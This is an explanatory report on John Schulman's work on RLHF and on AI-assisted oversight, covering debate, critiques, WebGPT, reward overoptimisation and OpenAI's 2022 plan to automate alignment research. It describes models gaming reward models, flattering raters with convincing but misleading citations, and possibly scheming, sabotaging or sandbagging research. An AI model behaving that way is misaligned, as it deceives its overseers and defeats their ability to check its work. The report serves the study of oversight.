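# John Schulman on using AI systems to help align and supervise AI

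## Training on human judgements, and Schulman's argument of 2021

John Schulman, a machine-learning researcher, co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and later moved to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab. Since 2021 he has argued publicly that people will need help from AI models to judge what AI models do. The argument grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its output and so depends on those judgements being sound.

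Schulman came to the subject from robotics. According to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*, he studied physics at Caltech and briefly neuroscience at Berkeley, then took a doctorate there in computer science, working on robots and on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. His best-known algorithms, trust region policy optimisation and its successor PPO, keep training stable by limiting how much a single round can change a program's behaviour. In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL he traced his change of direction to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. GPT-3 impressed him, but it was hard to get useful work out of it because it had been trained only to imitate text. Reinforcement learning could supply a better objective if someone could specify the reward. Benchmark designers write the reward in code, but for most real tasks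 a person has to judge whether the AI did well. Schulman defines alignment along the same lines, as the problem of getting a model "to try to do the right thing", as distinct from making it able to.

### How RLHF works

In the procedure that Schulman described on TalkRL, people first demonstrate the task, and developers train the model to imitate them. The model then produces pairs of answers to the same question, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices.

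The next step is reinforcement learning. The original model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide a lot of training. Developers can also skip reinforcement learning, generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. After a while, the model's answers become less like the ones that people compared, and some score well only because of errors in the reward model. The developers therefore collect new comparisons on the new answers, refit the reward model and train again.

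Schulman complained that a rater might spend half an hour on one comparison, and that training would then use only one bit of information from it, which answer won. He and his colleagues had also collected separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but found them of little use.

He nevertheless thought RLHF had some philosophical backing. Stuart Russell, who sat on his doctoral committee, holds that a powerful AI should stay uncertain about what people want and keep trying to find out. Schulman agreed, and described RLHF as a practical step towards that behaviour. The resemblance is loose, because reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise the score as if the score were correct. It is the developers who question the score and go back to people for more comparisons.

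### Where the rater fails

Schulman worried less about random disagreement among raters than about consistent bias, since a large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one. His example was that people often prefer longer answers, so the model becomes verbose unless raters are told to reward brevity. Training amplifies any such flaw because it pushes the model toward whatever the reward model overrates. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how this overoptimisation typically proceeds, with the training score continuing to climb while separate measures of quality peak and then decline.

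New comparisons help when the reward model predicts the raters' preferences incorrectly, but not when the raters themselves are wrong. Suppose a model submits a 4,000-line change to a shop's payment system, and a rater has to choose between it and another version. The code is tidy and the tests pass, but one function charges a customer twice if two requests arrive at the same moment. The rater misses this bug and prefers the tidy version, and the reward model accurately learns that preference. Another batch of comparisons would repeat the mistake, and further training would reward the model for making code look sound but not for removing a bug that no rater can find.

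Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks like this one, which people cannot reliably judge without help. Three proposals were current when Schulman began writing about the problem.

In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so a judge who could not settle the question alone can still pick the honest side.

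In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to directly give the answers this slow process produces, and repeat the cycle with the new model as the helper.

In recursive reward modelling, developers first use RLHF to train assistants on narrow tasks that people can judge, such as checking whether a source supports a sentence. The assistants then help people compare outputs on a harder task, and developers use those comparisons to train the next reward model.

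In a comment on someone else's post, Schulman described a format for debate and asked why it would not work. Each debater would write a full argument in language the judge can follow, read the opponent's, and then be allowed to quote short passages from it. The honest debater should always be able to point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest one would have to produce the supporting sentences. The judge would then need to check only a few lines at a time.

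### The dialogue of June 2021

Schulman's *Frequent arguments about alignment* (2021) is a dialogue between a Skeptic, who doubts that alignment research is worth much, and an Advocate, who wants more of it. Schulman based it on conversations with machine-learning researchers outside the safety field. Jan Leike, a colleague at OpenAI, and others gave feedback on drafts. Schulman wrote that he mostly endorsed the Advocate but that the Skeptic "isn't a strawman and makes some decent points". One reader objected that the Advocate gets three to six times as much space as the Skeptic.

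The Skeptic first claims that alignment gets easier as models get smarter. A powerful enough model will have learned the difference between human smiles and human wellbeing, or between truth and popular misconception, so the user need only ask it to play a wise and benevolent adviser. The Advocate answers that a model can know something without acting on it. A model trained only to imitate will repeat the mistakes of typical authors even when it could recognise them. Prompting doesn't fully avoid training either, because finding a good prompt requires testing candidates on a set of examples, which is in effect a poor way of training the prompt. The Advocate concludes that some final training step is unavoidable.

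The Advocate then lists ways to do that step well. Developers can fine-tune the model on good data from trusted experts. They can use reinforcement learning to optimise the objective they really care about, which is usually hard to measure. They can also "leverage models' own capabilities to help humans to demonstrate correct behavior" and to judge what models do. As examples of this last approach, Schulman names debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, and mentions an early version in which a model retrieves evidence for human judges.

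That is the first public statement of the position this report traces. It is modest, since the model helps people produce the two ordinary kinds of training data, demonstrations and judgements, and a person still makes the final judgement. Schulman does not say in the post when this help becomes necessary, but on TalkRL the following year he said that models at or below human level are fairly easy to supervise, and that supervision becomes difficult when a task is very hard or requires wide technical knowledge.

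The Advocate later grants half of the Skeptic's opening claim, saying that smarter models make alignment easier in some ways and harder in others. They get better at gaming a reward, for instance by writing answers that seem insightful but are useless or worse, and in time they will be able to deceive people on purpose. A mild version of gaming already existed in the verbose answers that raters were rewarding, but deliberate deception was a forecast about models that did not yet exist.

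Together, the two passages raise a problem that the Advocate never addresses. The ability that makes a model useful to a rater also makes it better at misleading the rater, so why should the rater trust its help? Retrieved evidence is a partial answer, because the rater can check the source. Debate is another, because each model gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument. Both work only if checking the help is easier than checking the original answer, which has to be tested by experiment for a given task.

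One commenter on *Frequent arguments about alignment* called the reinforcement learning step "very dangerous". The commenter argued that a language model trained only to predict text is not optimising the thing people use it for, so it avoids the usual problem that a target stops measuring what it was meant to measure once somebody optimises it. On this view, training on an explicit objective removes that protection. Schulman did not reply in the thread, but in a separate discussion he conceded a similar point, that a model is less goal-directed after learning from a fixed body of text than after repeated reinforcement of its own samples. He added that even the text-trained model is somewhat goal-directed, since it has to simulate people with goals in order to predict them. This narrows the objection but does not remove it, because on his own account the step he recommends makes models more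 like the agents that people worry about.

Another commenter thought "misalignment" had come to mean two different things. In the older arguments it meant an AI with large-scale goals of its own that might kill everyone in pursuit of them, while people now used it for models that do not quite do what their users want. GPT-3's failures are plainly evidence of the milder problem. The commenter suggested that GPT-3 might even be reassuring about the graver one, because it seemed quite intelligent without being much of an agent. The commenter also wrote out an Advocate's possible reply, that agency comes in degrees and that future systems will learn the wrong goals for the same reason GPT-3 did, and sympathized with both sides. Schulman did not respond, and this seems the most serious gap in the post. His definition of alignment, trying to do the right thing, applies equally to a chatbot that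 rambles and an AI that schemes, and success in fixing the first is weak evidence about the second.

Jonathan Uesato answered Schulman's request for a better critique. He agreed that learning from human preferences works better than prompting, but proposed a stronger Skeptic who also agrees and asks why anything more is needed. This Skeptic suggests that ordinary RLHF, with some improvised help for the raters, may be enough, and that work on interpreting models or on hidden deceptive goals could wait. Uesato sided with the Advocate here too, but said that the case was harder to make and that he had no reply as short or convincing as Schulman's.

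### Alignment as a separate field, and when to begin

The Skeptic next asks whether alignment differs from the rest of AI research. RLHF could improve email autocomplete, and its biggest demonstration at the time was summarisation, an old problem with no special link to safety. The Advocate concedes that nobody can fully separate the two but argues that alignment work pushes in a different direction, by making it easier to optimise things that are hard to measure, such as helpfulness or truth. Greater capability sometimes helps with that too, but it also makes a model more harmful when the target is easy to measure, such as advertising clicks or time spent with a chatbot. Since alignment is seldom the quickest way to improve a product, a company needs teams that will champion it when it brings no short-term benefit.

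One reader wanted a stronger claim, that in practice people with safety motives had done most of the work on human feedback with large models and product developers had not bothered. Schulman replied that this was a good point but might be "a historical accident". His caution looks right in hindsight, since seventeen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose creation he led, and RLHF became standard commercial practice. A reader also asked why a company should have a separate safety team, given that bridge builders do not have a separate team to stop the bridge falling down. Schulman answered that, in his experience, people and teams make the most progress when they specialise.

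Lastly, the Skeptic proposes waiting, on the grounds that researchers cannot learn much about supervising superhuman models until they have some. The Advocate agrees that progress is faster when one can observe the problem, but sees risks in delay. Companies will ship products that chase revenue and engagement, and regulators cannot make them adopt a method that does not exist. Later, AI may become so useful that people feel obliged to let it run companies and make many of their decisions, before the conceptual advances needed to do this safely are ready. Schulman added that, in his experience, progress was not limited by a lack of larger models, and that researchers could do a lot to improve RLHF with the ones they had.

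For examples, he pointed to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which he had already praised in a comment as similar to OpenAI's own work. Cotra observed that GPT-3 had been trained on enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to answer like them. A Go program can learn from wins and losses alone, but health advice has no such signal, and the people giving feedback may know less than the model. Cotra proposed practising for the harder problem to come by having non-experts get expert-level work from a model without involving experts in the training.

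The sharpest objection under Cotra's post also applies to Schulman's programme. A commenter expected such projects to produce things that look good to human supervisors without being good, and compared the rater to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. The owner has to rely on a lawyer to turn their wishes into a contract, and even after centuries of practice, owners who also know the law still tend to get better contracts. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but thought the most impressive results would come from projects that went beyond plain human feedback. Another reader suggested measuring progress more simply, by checking whether people supervise a model better with a given tool than without it.

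## Using models to help people check answers, 2021 to 2023

By the summer of 2022, OpenAI's official research plan included the help that Schulman's Advocate had recommended. Schulman, Jan Leike and Jeffrey Wu signed the plan, a blog post dated 24 August and titled *Our approach to alignment research*. It divided the company's alignment work into three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation and, as a longer-term aim, training them to do alignment research.

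RLHF was OpenAI's main way of aligning its products, but the three authors conceded that it "assumes that humans can accurately evaluate the tasks our AI systems are doing". They thought people were still fairly good at this, but expected them to have trouble evaluating tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, where a model might learn to tell its raters what they want to hear.

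The second pillar was their answer, and it mainly followed recursive reward modelling. They gave four examples. One model summarised books, and wrote chapter summaries to help raters who had not read the book. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links so that raters could check facts. A third wrote critiques of its own output. The fourth example was a set of coding tasks, still in preparation, that people could not reliably evaluate without help. They particularly wanted help in telling correct solutions from misleading ones, because a capable system may propose something right that looks strange. They cited move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

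Schulman gave his own account on TalkRL later that year and said he was working on this pillar himself. He described a scheme in which one model answers a question, another points out flaws in the answer, and a person judges the answer after reading the critique. In the payment-system example, the critique might be that two simultaneous requests both pass a certain check, so the customer pays twice. A rater who would never have found that bug in 4,000 lines of code can confirm it by reading one function. The person still decides, as in the 2021 dialogue, but now has a list of things to check.

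### Citations as an aid to raters

The web-browsing model was WebGPT, a project that Schulman led jointly with three colleagues. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting. The model collected quotations as it browsed, then used them to write an answer with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of how to use the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

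The best version produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. For a comparison with the top-voted Reddit answers, the researchers removed the references and hired new raters, who preferred the model's answers 69 per cent of the time.

The references let raters judge whether a quoted passage supported a claim, which takes careful reading but not the expertise or research needed to decide whether a claim about, say, medieval history is true. Clear rules are also easier to write for this task, which should make raters agree more often. Schulman said on TalkRL that his raters did not necessarily know anything about the topics and would have found the work "really hard" without citations. He thought the project had "kind of validated" that citations make good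 feedback possible in such a domain.

The evidence for that is indirect. Both percentages measure the quality of the model's answers, and the main experiments did not have raters judge the same answers with and without references. The model beat the demonstrators, which suggests that the comparisons carried useful information. But the raters who produced the 56 per cent figure also saw references, so references that misled people during training could have inflated that score as well.

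WebGPT showed some sign of that danger. When asked whether people succeed if they dream of something and make a wish, it answered that a wish can come true by the power of thought, and quoted an unreliable source in support. A rater who checks only whether the source supports the answer would pass it. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole, and they suggested debate as a remedy.

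### An experiment with critiques

Other OpenAI researchers, including Saunders, Yeh, Leike and Wu, ran a more direct test in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Schulman gave feedback on the paper but was not an author. The researchers trained language models both to summarise some aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

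The researchers asked raters to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing an honest job, and some from people told to plant a flaw that would be hard to detect.

Raters with assistance found about 50 per cent more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, up from 54 per cent, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often omissions, but raters also found more serious ones. They took about as long as they did without assistance.

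Assisted raters might have listed more flaws only because they accepted bad criticisms. The planted flaws were a way to check this, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong. Unaided raters found these flaws 27 per cent of the time and assisted raters 45 per cent, with an error of about five points on each figure. The same people judged 71 per cent of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of the unaided raters'. The assistance therefore helped, but assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

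According to an appendix, the team had first tried showing critiques to people who were choosing between two summaries, because RLHF learns from comparisons. They took the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer and tested whether critiques brought one person's judgement closer to it. Critiques written by humans did so to a statistically significant degree, but critiques written by the model produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because it needed too much labelling to detect an effect. They also did not train the summariser on assisted judgements. The paper's results support the claim that critiques help people notice flaws, but do not show that critiques produce better training data.

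The tasks were also fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues thought assistance should matter more on harder tasks, where people can miss more, but acknowledged that the result might not hold for them.

### How critiques changed with model size

AI-assisted evaluation will fail just when people need it if larger models get better at hiding flaws faster than they get better at explaining them. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing five models of increasing ability. The better models' summaries were harder to fault. Raters found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15 per cent of the weakest models' summaries, but in more than 30 per cent of the best models'. The critiques improved faster, though, so larger models more often gave a helpful critique of their own flawed work. The pattern was similar but less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition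 and alphabetical sorting. The researchers saw no strong reason to consider it a general law, and did not know whether it would hold if both the summariser and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

They also looked for flaws that a model could detect but did not explain. Each model could estimate the probability that a summary contained a flaw. The researchers chose the better of two summaries using this estimate, then chose again using the model's critiques, with a person judging how valid and severe each critique was. For summarisation, the estimate led to better choices than the critiques did, and the difference did not shrink as models grew. Larger models apparently still had relevant information that their critiques left out.

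That matters because a rater cannot do much with a model's unexplained suspicion that a summary is bad. A rater who trusts it is letting the model make the judgement, but if the rater ignores it, training will reward some summaries that the model could already recognise as poor. The gap between the model's critiques and its bare estimates varied by task, and the critiques did better on addition and a reading-comprehension test. This may be partly because the model could try out a doubtful critique and have the human, or an automatic checker standing in for one, reject it.

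### The helper as an imperfect judge

The main objection to this approach is that an AI helper makes mistakes too. In the August 2022 post, Leike, Schulman and Wu warned that assistance could "amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases, or vulnerabilities" in the assistant. One helper may advise on every comparison in a dataset, so anything it habitually overlooks becomes a consistent bias. Schulman worried more about this kind of error than about random disagreement. Raters may not correct the helper's mistakes either. In the critique experiment, they edited only about 15 per cent of the model's critiques they adopted.

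Schulman said on TalkRL that a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model is "going to exploit the errors" in it. He distinguished this from a model's ordinary failures on unfamiliar input, because training searches for inputs that the reward model gets wrong.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect that autumn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. Finally, they selected answers that scored highly on a small reward model, or trained a model to produce them, and tracked how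 the gold score changed.

The simplest way to apply such pressure is to keep the highest-scoring of n answers, which is known as best-of-n sampling. The researchers measured the pressure by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the selected answers with the model's ordinary ones, and it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of that quantity, the gold score followed the formula

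R = d(a − bd),

where R is the improvement over the model's ordinary answers. The number a describes how quickly selection improves quality at first, and b how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. The score peaks at d = a/2b. In an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.25, it behaves as follows.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
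| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from six. The small reward model's own score doesn't show the decline, because it keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which follows the formula R = d(a − b log d) with different values of a and b.

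Some of the reward model's errors are random, so picking the answer with the highest score partly means picking one whose score is too high by chance. In the simplest version of this account, if random error varies as much as true quality does, only half of any increase in the score reflects better quality. Random error slows improvement but cannot reverse it. The researchers attributed most of the decline to a different kind of error, which arises with answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

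Larger reward models were harder to exploit, as were those trained on more data, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The larger of the two answering models tested did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. The researchers' calculations suggested that regularly refitting the reward model on new comparisons should recover some of the lost quality, which fits Schulman's description of RLHF as a repeated cycle.

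The result applies only partly to AI-assisted evaluation. The gold judge is correct by definition, so the experiment covers errors that a reward model makes in learning from its labels, but not errors in the labels themselves. Gao and colleagues called this their main limitation, and gave the example of people choosing answers that only appear to do what they want. AI assistance is supposed to reduce such errors, and the paper mentions recursive reward modelling as a way to do it. A good critic could therefore improve the labels even though the reward model remains open to exploitation.

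If developers trained the critic hard to produce critiques that raters approve of, though, it too might become more persuasive and less accurate after a certain point. The critics in the 2022 experiment had only imitated human examples, so that experiment could not reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues added that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately and that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

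*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) builds on the 2022 experiment. It cites a 2024 finding by Rafailov and colleagues that quality also rises and then falls in methods that use no separate reward model.

### Schulman's talks of 2023

In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an invited talk at the large machine-learning conference ICML, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. For instance, a rater's choice only approximates what people want, and the reward model only approximates the rater's choices.

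Nathan Lambert, who writes about RLHF, attended the talk and described it in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. He was frustrated that public research on overoptimisation relied on simulated judges, but noted that Schulman was "pretty convinced" by the resulting formulas. By Lambert's account, Schulman ended the talk by pointing towards AI assistance for human labellers, to improve the quality and speed of their work, so he was still recommending such help after measuring how an imperfect judge fails.

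His talk at Berkeley that year was mostly about hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. Scalable oversight took up about three minutes near the end, according to the chapter times from UC Berkeley EECS. The discussion of hallucination raised a different difficulty for human supervision. As The Decoder reported Schulman's argument, if people train a model to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, but the model never learned that fact, the correct example teaches it to give answers it has no basis for. The people who write the examples usually cannot tell which facts the model has learned. Citations and critiques do not solve this by themselves, because they can help a rater establish that an answer is true but not whether the model had any basis for it.

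During the same visit he told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that an AI takeover was "quite unlikely", because models at the time learned only to produce a single message that a human reader would approve of and had no long-term goals. If he was right, the failures of a model that helps people check answers are more likely to be errors and flattery than planned deception. His reasoning is less reassuring about systems that carry out long tasks.

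### Better feedback for an AI judge

By 2026, researchers often used a language model as the judge during training and saved scarce expert attention for correcting it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested this approach on two tasks without a clear right answer, writing short stories and planning alignment research experiments. A small model did each task, and a judge of similar strength scored its work. A much stronger model took the place of the human expert, so the experiment is about improving an AI judge and gives no direct evidence about human raters.

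Training against the uncorrected judge soon led to overoptimisation. Even when the researchers stopped at the best point, they obtained only 8 per cent of the improvement achieved by training directly on the expert's scores for stories, and 39 per cent for research plans. Adding the expert's advice to the judge's instructions raised the figure for stories to about 35 per cent, but research plans also reached only about 35 per cent, which was no improvement.

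Retraining the judge at intervals on the expert's full written assessments worked much better. It recovered about 80 per cent of the possible improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of it on research plans with 10 times fewer. In the story task, overoptimisation began sooner when the judge learned only from the expert's numerical scores. The expert's written reasons helped in this experiment, although Schulman's team had gained little from collecting more than a simple preference.

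## Handing alignment research to AI: the 2022 plan and its critics

The third pillar of the plan that Leike, Schulman and Wu signed in August 2022 was to train AI systems to do alignment research, not only to help people check answers. These systems would gradually take over the work of inventing, testing and improving alignment methods. OpenAI hoped to make models so well aligned that researchers could hand them "almost all of the cognitive labor" involved. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that existing models were not yet capable enough, and Schulman said on TalkRL later that year that this stage was the furthest off.

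Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows an alignment method that will keep working however capable AI becomes, and finding one is probably very difficult.
2. Judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with help from AI.
3. An AI system needs only human-level ability in the relevant fields to do this research as well as people do.
4. Such a narrow system is easier to align than a general-purpose one, or one much smarter than people.
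5. People can therefore move from doing the research to reviewing it, and use the results to align the next generation of systems.

The authors thought language models suited the job because the models had learned a lot about human values from the internet, and because much of the research consists of writing and coding, which can be done without unrestricted internet access. They added that a language model that has had only its initial training is not an independent agent with its own goals.

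Leike answered critics of the plan in online discussions. The replies quoted from him below are his own, and Schulman did not sign them.

### Checking research and producing it

The plan depends mainly on the premise that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, because people can safely hand over only work that they can check. Critics objected that an AI could write an alignment proposal that looks right but is wrong. Leike strongly agreed that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell such proposals from good ones, and he distinguished two versions of the premise. In the strong version, unaided people never accept a bad proposal, though they may reject some good ones. If that were true, ordinary RLHF would be enough. Leike thought it unlikely, but did not rule it out for the first systems able to do useful research. In the weak version, people with AI assistance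 are better at judging proposals than at writing them, and he was fairly optimistic about that.

He cared more about wrongly accepted proposals than about missed good ones. To illustrate why with invented numbers, if 1 proposal in 100 is sound, and reviewers accept 30 per cent of the sound ones and 1 per cent of the rest, then out of 10,000 proposals they accept 30 sound ones and 99 unsound ones. If reviewers miss too many good proposals, the AI can write more, but the proportion of accepted proposals that are bad stays the same. For 97 per cent of accepted proposals to be sound, reviewers would have to accept only 1 in 10,000 of the bad ones. Overoptimisation against their verdicts would make this harder still.

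Leike also argued that if judging research is no easier than producing it, human researchers are in "pretty big trouble" as well, because they could not convince anyone to adopt a good proposal. That is a fair point against critics who would rather rely on people alone. But as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), a reviewer usually has grounds to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and may have no such grounds with an AI. The reviewer then has to verify from the work itself everything they would otherwise take on trust.

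In a 2023 critique, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, accepted that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, but said it is still difficult. Specialists disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, including whether RLHF has helped. Ladish wanted OpenAI to say which kinds of research its AI assistants would do and how people would assess that research. He suggested interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because progress there seemed easier to judge than progress on getting an AI to accept correction. Many problems with correction may appear only in systems that are already dangerous.

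The premise is weakest for philosophy. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory and AI, argued that alignment research includes philosophical problems, such as what an assistant should do when its user's values are confused. If AI turns out to be bad at philosophy, the rest of the research will have to wait for human philosophers. If it is persuasive but wrong, people may accept conclusions they would have rejected after more thought.

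Leike conceded much of this. He was less optimistic about AI help in philosophy than in technical research, and was not sure that judging philosophical work is always easier than producing it. He wrote that it is easier to imagine a charismatic manifesto that nobody can refute than a false claim about mathematics or data that is equally hard to expose. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks would require solving many new philosophical problems. He counted much of decision theory as part of a model's general ability, and thought questions about the moral status of AI could wait.

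Dai replied that even a short list could be a big problem, and that people would soon face persuasive arguments for giving AI legal rights whether or not researchers were ready. Dai asked Leike how likely the plan was to work, fail visibly, or seem to work while people were being fooled. Dai also proposed training AI simultaneously on every kind of reasoning that alignment needs, so that developers would learn early if philosophy was lagging. Leike's concession limits the premise to technical research and leaves the philosophical part open.

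Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. People have a good record of judging research that aims to improve a number or that resembles ordinary experimental science. Their record is much poorer in what he calls conceptual research, where reviewers can only think and argue. Much alignment work is experimental, but overall strategies are conceptual, and safety cases, the arguments that a given system is safe enough to use, are partly conceptual.

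He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI equal to the best human alignment researchers mainly through experimental work. They could then have it run many experiments on how to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them, much as OpenAI's critique experiment did with summaries. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

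These experiments need a way to score the outcome. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work. If that is right, Carlsmith's route needs, from the start, some of the judgement it is supposed to supply, and people would have to provide that part themselves.

A sharper warning came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so honest but mistaken agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment. Developers would then unknowingly release a misaligned system.

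Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, nonetheless does not think the problem is hopeless. In a debate that August, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), he signalled strong disagreement when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, told him that aligning superhuman AI is more or less beyond current human institutions.

### Danger in the system that helps

OpenAI's 2022 plan contains the best objection to the premise that a narrow research system is easier to align. According to the plan, even the weakest models able to help with alignment research might "already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case OpenAI would not get much help from its own systems.

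Ladish thought this likely. To solve the whole problem, an assistant would need to reason well about human values, understand the most advanced engineering and cope with systems that work against their overseers. An AI that can do all of this is close to a general one, and Ladish expected superhuman systems to follow soon after. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but that the first serious failure of a powerful enough system may leave nobody able to correct it. If the assistant is already that powerful, OpenAI's method of trying things and fixing what breaks no longer applies.

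In reply to a similar worry, Leike asked how much long-range planning 95 or 99 per cent of alignment work requires. A program trained by reinforcement learning to prove theorems plans, but nothing that happens after the current theorem affects its choices. He thought a lot would depend on how long a stretch of work developers reward at once. Carlsmith likewise argues that a field can have a distant goal without each AI working in it having one.

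Carlsmith also argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves, they can also align a system that only matches the best human researchers, so starting with such a system cannot be the harder route. This is a good reason to prefer that route to unaided human effort, but it doesn't show whether either will succeed in time.

He considered it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming. If later models are, he sees some chance of getting useful experimental work from them under tight restrictions, though the idea "should scare us". Reviewers would have to catch deliberate sabotage, which scientists have rarely had to do when judging each other's work, and the AI might also deliberately do worse research than it could.

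The 2022 premise rested partly on the claim that language models were not independent agents by default. That claim is weaker now, because the systems that developers use for research choose their own experiments and work for days.

### Help for the other side of AI research

Ladish's other main objection was that an assistant good at alignment research would also be good at AI research in general. OpenAI could use it to build more capable models faster, and it might speed up that work more than alignment research.

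Leike had acknowledged this risk in a March 2022 essay. He wrote that experimental alignment research involves mostly the same daily work as other machine-learning research, so by the time AI contributes significantly to alignment, it may already be automating the rest of the field. He expected that automation to happen anyway as models improved, and concluded that building an AI alignment researcher would not change the overall pace. Ladish found this reply strange, because alignment research may still fall behind even if OpenAI's project doesn't affect the speed of AI progress.

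Carlsmith adds that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that safety researchers contribute little to the total, and that these researchers can concentrate on using AI labour well once it exists. He also says that slowing AI development remains extremely important even if automating alignment research succeeds. His version of the plan is therefore more demanding than OpenAI's published version, whose third pillar did not depend on any slowdown.

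By 2026 the two kinds of automation had become hard to separate even as goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company could make its models better at mathematical research but gives this a lower priority. Pachocki's reason is that the company feels urgency about automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors. Mowshowitz objected that the two look like very similar technical targets. Pachocki's account also challenges Leike's reply, because he describes the direction of progress as partly a company's choice.

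### What the plan left out

Among its other limitations, the plan listed too little attention to interpretability and to robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and said that OpenAI had underinvested in both. Ladish considered the neglect of interpretability serious. A model that only appears aligned will pass tests of its behaviour, so detecting it would require tools for looking inside the model, which nobody had yet built. He would have felt much better about the plan if it had made building those tools a main task for the AI assistants. Leike later named automated interpretability as a core part of the work, along with adversarial testing and research on how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

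The authors also expected AI to progress fairly continuously from current models to much more powerful ones. If it changed abruptly, most of what they had learned from models like InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, might not be directly useful. Ladish doubted that these lessons would carry over even without an abrupt change.

Finally, the whole plan concentrates on the training signal, the judgements from which a model learns. It acknowledges that the hardest problems might lie elsewhere, but argues that a good signal will be necessary in any case. That is probably true, but two models can score the same in training and behave differently in situations that training never covered, so a better signal does not by itself settle which of the two a developer has built.

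### Experiments with AI researchers

In 2022, the plan's critics and defenders had no working automated researcher to argue about. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was a coauthor.

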